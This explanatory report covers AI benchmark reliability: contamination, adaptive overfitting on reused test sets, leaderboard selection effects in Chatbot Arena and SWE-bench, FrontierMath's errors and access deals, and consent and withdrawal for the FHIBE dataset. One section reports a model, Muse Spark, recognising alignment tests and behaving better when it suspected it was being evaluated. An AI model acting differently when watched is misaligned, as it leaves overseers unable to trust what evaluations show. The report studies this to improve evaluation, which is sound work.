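These checks make heavy contamination unlikely, but a few doubts remain. Without adequate passages, the four models that Spörer tested last, which had the latest training cut-offs, got 20–29% right, compared with 6.6% for the weakest model. Leakage could explain this, but these models may also have been better at using incomplete passages, and a different AI model graded their answers. Spörer can't separate these explanations. The reports' small share of a typical model's training data, about 0.001% if they were included, is weak evidence against contamination, because SWE-bench Verified is also tiny and models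 memorized parts of it. How often a text appears online probably matters more than its share of the total.

None of these methods can prove that a model has not seen the test data. Angulo and colleagues accept this and propose a standard disclosure form on which "unknown" is a valid answer. They also had two outside coders examine 41 documents that report or describe evaluations, and none of the documents addressed all five types of exposure. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the audit's more detailed figures are less reliable.

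### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested without having learned the answers. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will lie when a user tells it to, because a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual. Meta's Muse Spark report compares how often the model identified public and internal tests as tests.

Meta used a language model to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for any hint that Muse Spark suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such hints appeared at an average rate of 17.6% on six public evaluations and 1.0% on three internal ones that nobody had discussed publicly. The report's summary gives slightly different figures, 19.8% and 2.0%.

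The size of the difference depends on how the rates are averaged. The 17.6% average gives each evaluation equal weight, and two versions of DeceptionBench, a public test of honesty, raise it with rates of almost 36%. IHEval, by far the largest public test, had a rate of 6.8%. If every sample counts equally, Meta's figures give about 9.9% for the public tests and 1.2% for the internal ones, so Muse Spark still expressed suspicion about eight times as often on public tests.

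Meta suggests that the model may have trained on public discussions of the tests, or that the internal tests may have looked more realistic. The tests also differ in subject. The public ones include scenarios in which a user orders the model to lie, which are easy to recognize as tests, while the internal ones cover matters such as flattery and unclear requests. To find out whether publication is responsible, Meta could write new, unpublished scenarios in the style of DeceptionBench and see whether the model suspects a test less often.

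Muse Spark behaved differently in three evaluations when it voiced suspicion. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information, it was right 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% when it didn't. It also invented details about missing images less often, in 14% of samples against 32%, and followed the correct instruction slightly more often when instructions conflicted. Meta warns that another factor, such as the type of question, could cause both the suspicion and the better behaviour.

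Suspicion had little effect on the overall scores. Muse Spark expressed suspicion of being tested in 8.5% of AbstentionBench samples, so even if this caused the whole difference, it would have raised the score by only about 2 points. But the method counts only suspicion that the model writes down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported more suspicion in Muse Spark than in any other model it had tested, and it used its own internal tests, so keeping a test private evidently doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test.

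## What happens when developers keep choosing models by the same scores?

Test scores can mislead developers even when no model has seen the questions or answers. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, tests them all on the same items and releases the one with the highest score. Some versions will happen to suit those particular items, so the highest score partly reflects luck, and the released model will usually do a little worse on new items. If the company builds its next 20 versions from that model and tests them on the same items, the gap between scores on those items and on new ones can grow.

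Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, or the winner's curse when they mean a single choice among noisy scores.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls it common to pick a model's settings by its test scores, and suggests that researchers think comparing models this way is fair as long as everyone does it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar practice among language model developers, who try many prompts on benchmark items and report the best one's score. That score overstates how well the method will do on new data.

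### How much luck is in the best of 20?

Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 questions, and each version would get exactly 70% of an endless supply of similar questions right. The standard error of each score, which measures its typical chance variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 2.7 points. The company will therefore probably report about 72.7% for a version that is no better than the other 19.

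Versions of the same model aren't independent, however. They tend to fail the same items, and luck they all share can't put one ahead of the others. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

The right value of ρ depends on how the benchmark scores are combined and what is treated as the source of chance. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured ρ for five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen2.5 model on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. Across all the items together, the correlation was 0.90, which would cut the 2.7 points to 0.9. But the leaderboard they were studying averages the accuracy on each benchmark, so GSM8K's 1,319 items count as much as MMLU's 14,042, and GSM8K caused about 91% of the chance variation in the average. The versions agreed much less on GSM8K, and the correlation of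 their average scores was only 0.46, which leaves 2.0 of the 2.7 points. When Yang and Chen treated the choice of MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the source of chance, the correlation rose to 0.92.

This table repeats the calculation for tests of other sizes. It assumes 20 equally good versions with a true accuracy of 70%.

| Items in the test | A benchmark of that size | Advantage of the best if errors are independent | With correlation 0.46 | With correlation 0.90 |
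|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Remote Labor Index | 5.5 points | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 3.8 points | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | The example above | 2.7 points | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 14,079 | MMLU's test questions | 0.7 points | 0.5 | 0.2 |

### Why feedback makes it worse

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard guarantee for models that nobody has adjusted to the test. If a developer fixes k models in advance and scores them on n randomly drawn items, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting that chance to a tolerable risk δ and solving for ε gives a margin of

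√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 items and a 5% risk, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 5.8 for 20 and 9.4 for a million. These are worst-case limits that cover all k scores at once, so they are wider than the average advantage in the table. Because k is inside a logarithm, the margin grows slowly as developers test more models.

The guarantee fails once a developer uses earlier scores to design the next model, because that model then depends on the test items. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. On a test of yes/no questions, the attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question with the majority answer among them. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines their small advantages.

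By a rough calculation, the best of 400 random lists of answers to 1,000 questions would score about 55%. The majority vote would score about 64%, although the attacker would still get only 50% on new questions. The formula for fixed models gives an error bound of only 7 points for 401 submissions, but the majority vote's error would be about 14. In general, with k submissions and n questions, the error under such an attack grows with √(k/n) rather than √((ln k)/n).

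An automated search that tries thousands of small changes and keeps whatever raises the score can exploit chance much as submitting random answers can, even when the developer is honest.

### Revealing less with each submission

One response is to let developers reuse the test but limit what they learn from it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a "reusable holdout" called Thresholdout. Developers work freely with the training data, but only a program has access to the test data. When a developer asks whether a result from the training data holds up, the program checks it against the test data. If the two figures are close, the program confirms only that they are close, which is a single bit of information. Otherwise, it returns the test figure with random noise added.

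The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics so that no single record affects them much. Statisticians use it to protect people in a dataset. It also works here because a developer who can't learn about individual items can't fit a model to them. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer safely grows exponentially with the test set's size, n, provided that the number of results that fail the check grows no faster than n².

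Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits public leaderboards. A submission gets a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point, a developer whose best score is 70% and whose next model gets 70.4% learns only that the new model didn't beat the old one by a full point. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the organiser will announce at most about 100 improvements, however many models people submit. For k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error grows with the cube root of (log k)/n, so it rises very slowly as submissions increase.

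The drawback is that developers can't see small but real gains. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin on 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions. Its ranking barely differed from Kaggle's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Under the random-answer attack, the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected by chance, while Kaggle's became badly inflated.

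The Ladder may also explain why ordinary reuse sometimes does little harm. Researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following its rule.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports several criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size grows with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test size has to grow with √k, as it does for general adaptive questions.

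Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria, using random "routers" that send each question to one of two models. In one version, they learned a router's scores only when it set a new overall record. In the other, they learned its scores on every criterion whenever no earlier router was better on all of them. The final router came first on the reused test but not on held-back data in 49% of trials with the limited feedback and 95% with the fuller feedback. The attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

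### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

In the best-known checks on real benchmarks, reusing test sets did less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, after researchers had used the originals for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures closely. For ImageNet, they took Flickr pictures from a similar period and had crowd workers check them. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

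Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop. Years of tuning might have inflated the old scores, or the new pictures might have been harder.

To check whether tuning to the old test explained the lower scores on the new one, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Researchers had probably tuned the newer models more heavily, so those should have lost more accuracy if tuning was to blame, but they lost less. On ImageNet, AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. When the team built a test from only the easiest candidate pictures, the models' accuracies almost exactly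 matched the original ones.

This is good evidence that ImageNet's reuse didn't create imaginary progress, though the conclusion depends on the reasonable assumption that newer models had more tuning. The overall ranking hardly changed, but the order at the top was less stable. The leader on the old test fell to third on the new one, and the model that had been fourth, with 82.5% on the old test, moved up to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new test, to one decimal place.

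Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers divide the test data at random. Contestants see their scores on one part during the contest, but scores on the other part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings across 120 contests and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this result deeply surprising, since thousands of teams may enter the same contest.

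*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation. Models that make the same mistakes give a developer fewer chances to get a high score by luck, as the table's last column shows. Tests with many possible answers per item are also harder to exploit than yes/no tests.

Other papers measure how much information about the test a model could contain. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) measures how long a description a referee would need to rebuild the model, if the referee knew the field but had heard nothing since the benchmark appeared. A description of b bits can pick out at most 2ᵇ models, so the formula for fixed models applies with 2ᵇ in place of k. A short description has little room for facts about the test items. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that do machine learning research, which matters because an agent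 can try far more variants than a human team.

The reassurance has limits even in conventional machine learning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best settings and found no overtuning in about 60% of them. In the rest, the search moved to settings that scored better on the data used for the search but did worse on fresh data than settings it had already found.

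### Small leads on crowded leaderboards

Language model leaderboards are less reliable than ImageNet was, because the leading models are close together and some of the tests are small. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified when it listed 173 models. Two tied for first, each solving 79.2% of the 500 tasks. The researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for test size, they estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of the leading score.

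The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated effect of luck. Xu and colleagues could not reliably tell the top 13 models apart.

The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.5 would take a test of about 1,600 tasks, and cutting it to 0.1 would take about 40,000. Keeping the tasks secret would not reduce the bias, because it comes from choosing the highest score.

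Yang and Chen found a bleaker result for the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the higher-ranked model was not significantly better, even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants. Their method treats the individual question as the unit of random variation. Models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly.

### The argument over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. Its prompts keep changing, which should make it hard to overfit, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies could still gain an advantage by testing many variants privately and publishing only one score. They counted 27 private Meta models in the month before Llama 4's release. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

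As a check, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Their simulations of private testing are less useful because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

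LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and had nothing to do with real Arena data. It put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as new visitors voted. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit variants if there was capacity.

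The overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can exploit chance differences between identical models. The two copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, and by the same arithmetic as before, the best of 27 identical models with margins that wide would score about 20 points too high. The operator's figure of 11 points is plausible for models with more votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point advantage means winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent, which is small but can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

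LMArena is right that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model gains an 11-point advantage by luck over 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, all counted equally, the advantage falls to about 5.5 points. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected that LMArena's first reply skipped the more interesting issue, which is that companies could still pick the best of dozens of models and leave the other scores unpublished. New votes can't solve that, because the public never learns how many models a company tried or how the others performed.

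*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports part of each side's case. If Arena scores a released model only on votes collected after its release, a lucky score in private testing gives no lasting benefit. But a company can openly release several near-identical models, each with its own chance of a lucky score. In simulations based on Arena's published scores from January 2026, some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models beforehand. No model could then score higher than one its maker had ranked above it, so a company would have to guess in advance which copy would be lucky.

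Arena has accepted some of the criticism. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Companies may still test multiple variants, and Arena shares those results only with them.

### Training for the style of the test

Testing a model on new items can show whether its high score was due to luck, but not whether the developer trained it for the test's format or topics, because such training also raises scores on new items of the same kind.

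Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. They measured how often each beat another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Their MMLU scores hardly changed, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard. That is fair, but the contrast with MMLU still shows that a model can improve on one benchmark without improving on another.

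For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in Arena. Arena later said, in a statement that Willison quotes, that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly downloadable version. More votes for the experimental model would have confirmed that visitors liked it, but would not have shown how the public version would do.

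Commissioned data can have the same problem. For example, the model trained on GeoDE's photographs improved much more on GeoDE's test images than on DollarStreet. Developers can detect such specialisation with a second test from a different source, but not with more items from the first source.

### Does consent or purpose-built collection help?

The error in the formulas depends on the number of items, the number of models and how much developers learn from each score, not on whether people agreed to the use of their data or why an item was created. Some carefully commissioned tests are at a disadvantage because they are small. In the table, the error that luck could cause is about eight times as large for the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects as for MMLU's scraped test questions.

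Chance can also mislead developers who compare models by their scores on FHIBE's small groups. Suppose a face detector finds 90% of the faces in one group of 40 people and 80% in another, and a developer makes 20 variants that are no better or fairer than the original. Counting each person once, the standard error of the gap is about 7.9 points. Even if the variants' measured gaps correlate at 0.90, the smallest will be about 5 points, half the original gap. Sony's restrictions on training don't prevent this, since the developer only runs the models and compares their scores.

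Keeping the test data secret helps only if feedback is limited too. A company that never sees FHIBE's pictures could still overfit to them if it received an exact score for each group after every attempt, and separate scores for so many groups would worsen the problem Allouah and Duchi describe. An organiser that scores each finished model once reveals much less, even if the pictures came from the web.

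The most direct way to remove luck from a winning score is to test the winner on new items. If the company with 20 variants picks its winner on the first 1,000 items and then scores it once on 1,000 new ones, the expected score is the true 70%. Xu and colleagues did something similar with existing benchmarks, ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's original score was off by 2.4 points on average, and their statistical correction reduced the error to 0.7.

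New items have to come from the same population as the old ones, and the ImageNet replication shows how hard that is even for a team that copies the original procedure. It is safer to collect more items than the test needs and set a random part aside from the start. NitiBench+ has reserve questions set aside this way. Builders can do this with scraped or commissioned items, but those who rely on consent should tell participants that their data may be held for years before anyone tests a model on it.

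## What is gained and lost by restricting access to the test?

Keeping test items private protects them from overuse and from ending up in training data, but it also hides them from people who might notice mistakes. Benchmark builders mostly choose among four arrangements. In an open release, anyone can download the questions and answers. Under gated access, the builder gives them only to registered users who accept terms of use. Some builders publish part of the test and hide the rest, and others keep all of it private and publish only the scores.

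| Arrangement | Example | Who can check for errors | Who can reproduce a score | What can leak | Can a withdrawal reach every copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | MMLU | Anyone | Anyone | Everything, because copies spread across the web | No, because the builder doesn't know who has one |
| Gated access | FHIBE | Registered users | Registered users with the same version | Everything, if one user breaks the terms | Partly: the builder can contact users but can't check that they delete their copies |
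| Public part and hidden part | GIM | Anyone for the public part, the builder for the rest | Anyone, for the public part | The public part at once, hidden questions through the services that run the models | Not for the public part |
| Fully private | Scale AI's leaderboards | The organiser and anyone it chooses | The organiser | Questions, to the companies whose models it tests | Mostly, though those companies may have stored the questions |

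Open release is best for finding errors. For example, outsiders could audit the labels of popular test sets only because they could download them. But for photographs of people, the last two columns matter more.

### Why consent leads to gating

Sony could hardly have released FHIBE openly after what its recruiters told participants. According to Hutiri and Hoag, every invitation had to explain that Sony prohibited re-identification and that users of the data would have to agree to this. An open download would not have required that agreement. Participants also consented to particular purposes, mainly finding and reducing bias, so Sony needed to commit users to those purposes. It also needed to know who had the pictures, in case a participant later withdrew.

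Sony therefore asked users for their name, organisation, email address and intended use, and kept a record of everyone who downloaded the dataset. Its terms forbid users to identify participants or to share or alter the images, but users may change the annotations if they mark the changes as their own. Someone who finds a misplaced elbow marker can publish a correction without the picture, although Sony won't check the correction. Researchers with access can therefore still check the labels, but those in countries under a US embargo can't get access at all.

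The ban on training helps both participants and testers. It is meant to keep developers from testing models on pictures the models were trained on. The team's account for Springer Nature Communities says the ban is also meant to ensure that people use the demographic information to find bias and not to perpetuate it. Without the ban, a developer could use participants' answers about their ancestry to train software that guesses ancestry from a face.

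Sony can't detect most breaches of these terms. It doesn't track what users do with the files, and a company could add FHIBE's pictures to a training set of millions without anyone outside noticing. Users can also give a false name or purpose. A contract binds only the people who accept it, so someone who finds a leaked copy isn't bound by the terms, though Sony could still assert its ownership of the images. Participants probably can't enforce the terms themselves, because the agreement is between Sony and the user. They would have to rely on Sony or on privacy law.

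Sony can end a user's licence to FHIBE, while the builder of an open dataset has no comparable power. In October 2026, Sony ended the licences of everyone who had downloaded FHIBE from its website. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026) requires those users to delete all their copies, though Sony can't check whether they have. They can register again with Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform that now distributes the dataset under its own terms and a FHIBE licence.

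Sony's control over FHIBE makes results harder to reproduce. Whenever Sony releases a new version, it withdraws the old one, and users must delete their copies of the old one. A researcher who wants to verify a score from 2025 may find that the images used to produce it are no longer available.

### Who checks a private evaluator?

When the test is completely hidden, the public has to trust whoever runs it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 ICLR Blogposts essay, focuses on companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it ranked their models on its SEAL leaderboards. Such a company has an incentive to write tests that suit its clients. The essay doesn't show that Scale AI did so, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the prompts. Smaller developers who buy nothing from the evaluator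 may also be at a disadvantage.

The essay recommends that evaluators publish their financial interests, and it points to the barriers that financial firms put between divisions with conflicting duties. Such measures would help with financial conflicts of interest, but the essay also describes biases that could affect an honest evaluator. Its staff may write test prompts much like the ones it sold as training data. The same people may also write example answers for a client's model and later judge that model's replies, which will tend to sound right to them.

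The essay estimates the second effect by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for the annotators of two rival data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and each set of answers was used to train one small model. The two small models then responded to 805 new prompts, and both annotators judged the responses. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers in 407 of 803 comparisons (50.7%). Claude preferred the GPT-4o-trained model in only 314 (39.1%) and the model trained on its own answers in the other 489. On Chatbot Arena's rating scale, each small model scored 44 points higher when its own annotator was the judge.

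The essay puts GPT-4o's bias at 12.9% and Claude's at 10.5%, and suggests that the two may differ in how they judge. But both percentages come from the same gap of 93 comparisons, divided by different totals, so they don't show which judge was more biased. The experiment had no neutral judge to settle that. Human annotators also vary more than one AI model does, so the effect may be smaller among real staff. The bias would affect an open leaderboard too, but outsiders could repeat the comparison there with other judges.

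An organiser can reduce the risk by using more than one supplier. The Open ASR Leaderboard, which ranks speech recognition systems, combines public tests with hidden ones. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, ausyeternal and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 hidden sets from the data companies Appen and DataOceanAI, with scripted and conversational speech in five accents. Both companies also sell speech data for training, so they too may have a conflict of interest. But if a system did well only on one company's recordings, its results on the other's would reveal this.

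### FrontierMath's owner and its errors

Epoch AI has published more than most private evaluators about what went wrong with its test. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which Epoch AI agreed to give it only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, including results unfavorable to OpenAI, but it can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI can therefore study most of the test, while its competitors can't check whether the answers are right.

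Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI admits that many of them didn't know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most thought only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI has since promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

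The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even the 50 held-out problems would not be a proper test, because OpenAI would still see the questions, and he wanted its model tested on problems that nobody at the company had seen. Testing a model through OpenAI's own service also gives the company the questions, but only once the first test begins, and that test matters most. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so a company of OpenAI's size could afford to have 50 solved in advance. There is no evidence that it did, but withholding only the solutions is a weak safeguard.

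Errors in the FrontierMath problems turned out to be a bigger issue. Epoch AI first had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. When it later published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. On that assumption, it estimated that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach of the models of the time.

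Both figures were far too low. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flagged problems, Epoch AI released a second version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Some problems that had seemed too hard for AI may have had wrong answers.

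Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, relaying Epoch AI's announcement, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore did not badly mislead people comparing models, but the original scores understated how much mathematics AI could do.

Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of the errors. Only 12 of the 350 problems were public, and the only outside company with most of the solutions owned them. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the delay, because few people can check a research-level problem even if it is public, and Epoch AI's own reviewers missed most of the errors despite having full access. Coding tests have similar faults, but OpenAI was able to examine the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test it hadn't built, and publish the faults it found.

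Epoch AI now has a fairer policy for a separate set of unsolved problems. Its *FrontierMath* page for these problems offers anyone the programs that check solutions, for a fee and on the same terms, and rules out exclusive deals. The fee helps pay for new problems, since each solved one shrinks the benchmark. A university group with no budget may still be shut out, but a company can no longer buy access that its competitors can't have.

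### Does hiding the test make scores more accurate?

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to study what would change if every benchmark were hidden, since this can't be tested on the real AI industry. The simulation covers 40 monthly rounds and includes six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules made the strategic decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders.

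Each company has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (multi-step tasks that an AI carries out on its own). A benchmark's score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus random noise. Companies can't see the weights, but they infer them from their scores and invest in the areas that seem to raise those scores. Customers are satisfied if a model is good at what they need. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between the published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matches best.

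The crucial assumption concerns what it means to hide a test. In the simulation, the hidden items weigh the six abilities somewhat differently from the public ones. Scores also arrive later and contain more noise. Dave and colleagues compared five conditions:

- All 13 benchmarks public.
- Eight public, three partly hidden and two private.
- Mostly private.
- All private, with the weights shifted furthest.
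- A control in which results come from a hidden set but the weights stay the same.

When language models made the decisions, moving from all public to all private shrank the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. With fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks. In the control, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. The shifted weights, rather than the secrecy, therefore caused the pattern.

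In a simplified example, a model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge, and a public clinical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35. The model's score is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605. If the hidden version weighs the two equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the model knows no more medicine. In the simulation, companies had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it more, so hiding the clinical test gave them too much credit for reasoning.

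Dave and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on assumptions. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the gaps on clinical and legal reasoning no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules. When they measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction.

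The simulation also leaves out most of the reason for hiding a test, because none of its companies memorises answers. Dave and colleagues represent contamination with the same shift in weights they use for differences in content, so they can't estimate how much secrecy helps against models that have seen the questions. Their result does support a narrower warning that a hidden part may reward different abilities from the public part. Builders can check for this, as Patel and colleagues did with GIM. Its public and private problems gave nearly the same results, so GIM is probably closer to the simulation's control than to its fully private condition.

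### Refreshing the test or encoding it

Some builders avoid secrecy by replacing the questions regularly, as LiveClin's team plans to do every six months. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that this takes a lot of work and that developers soon absorb each new edition into their training data. Replacing the questions also makes progress hard to measure. If one model scores 60% on the spring edition and another scores 64% on the autumn edition, the second model may be better or its questions may be easier. A tester can solve this by running the older model on the new questions, but only while that model is still available.

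They also reject fully private tests, because a central evaluator limits how often developers can test, and the burden falls most heavily on open-source projects. Companies won't hand over their models to an evaluator, and if the evaluator uses a company's service instead, the company can see the questions.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose an alternative, which is to publish a test in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from. A transformer, the design behind most language models, turns each piece of a question into sets of numbers called keys and values. It stores these in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the question again for every word of its answer. Training on the question requires its text, because the model learns by predicting each piece from the ones before it. The published test would therefore contain the cache, one further internal state and the correct answers,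 but not the questions.

Such a release would have to meet three requirements:

- Irreversibility: recovering the original text must be too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile.
- Equivalence: a model must answer from the encoded version much as it would from the text.
- Interoperability: other models must be able to use it, although each model has its own internal numbers.

For the third, the builder would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model, and testers would calculate a translation from that model's numbers to those of the model they want to test. They could reuse the translation for other benchmarks that rely on the same anchor. Earlier experiments in which researchers joined the layers of one network to those of another suggest that this is possible, but Al-Lawati and colleagues don't test their proposal on a benchmark.

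The files would be large but manageable. For Llama 2 7B, a small model, the cache for 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) takes up about 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression. The method suits single questions with fixed answers. It works badly for conversations and for agents, whose actions change what they see next. It doesn't work at all for models that aren't transformers.

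Irreversibility is the weakest point. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct text from a cache, though these work much less well on newer model designs. They suggest adding noise, or keeping the anchor model's weights secret where a test contains personal data. Irreversibility also seems to conflict with equivalence, because whoever runs a model from a cache can add text after it, including an instruction to repeat the question. A model that responds as if it had read the question can probably follow that instruction, which would make the text available for training.

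Even if the encoding held, outsiders couldn't read the questions, so finding a wrong answer key would be no easier than it was with FrontierMath. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose that builders publish a sample of the questions as ordinary text and let others check that models score about the same on the encoded and original versions of existing benchmarks. The comparison would show whether the encoding had distorted the test, but it wouldn't reveal questions that were faulty from the start, because they would be faulty in both versions.

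## What happens when someone withdraws?

People who appear in FHIBE can change their minds after publication and have Sony take their pictures out, and they keep the money they earned. The procedure that Hutiri and Hoag describe has six steps:

1. The participant sends a request by email or through the FHIBE website. It can cover all of their data or only part of it.
2. Sony checks who they are and confirms that they want to withdraw.
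3. Sony deletes the pictures and the labels that go with them.
4. It puts other pictures in their place.
5. It publishes the result as a new version of the dataset and takes down the old one.
6. It emails everyone who downloaded FHIBE and tells them to delete their old copy.

Sony has committed to handling withdrawal requests within 30 days for as long as the dataset is available. To check who is asking, it must be able to match a name to a set of pictures, so it stores participants' names, email addresses and signed forms separately. The right to withdraw therefore requires Sony to hold more personal data than the benchmark needs. Sony must also know who has downloaded FHIBE so that it can email them about withdrawals. People now download the dataset from Mozilla Data Collective, and Sony says only that it "may receive" information about them from that platform.

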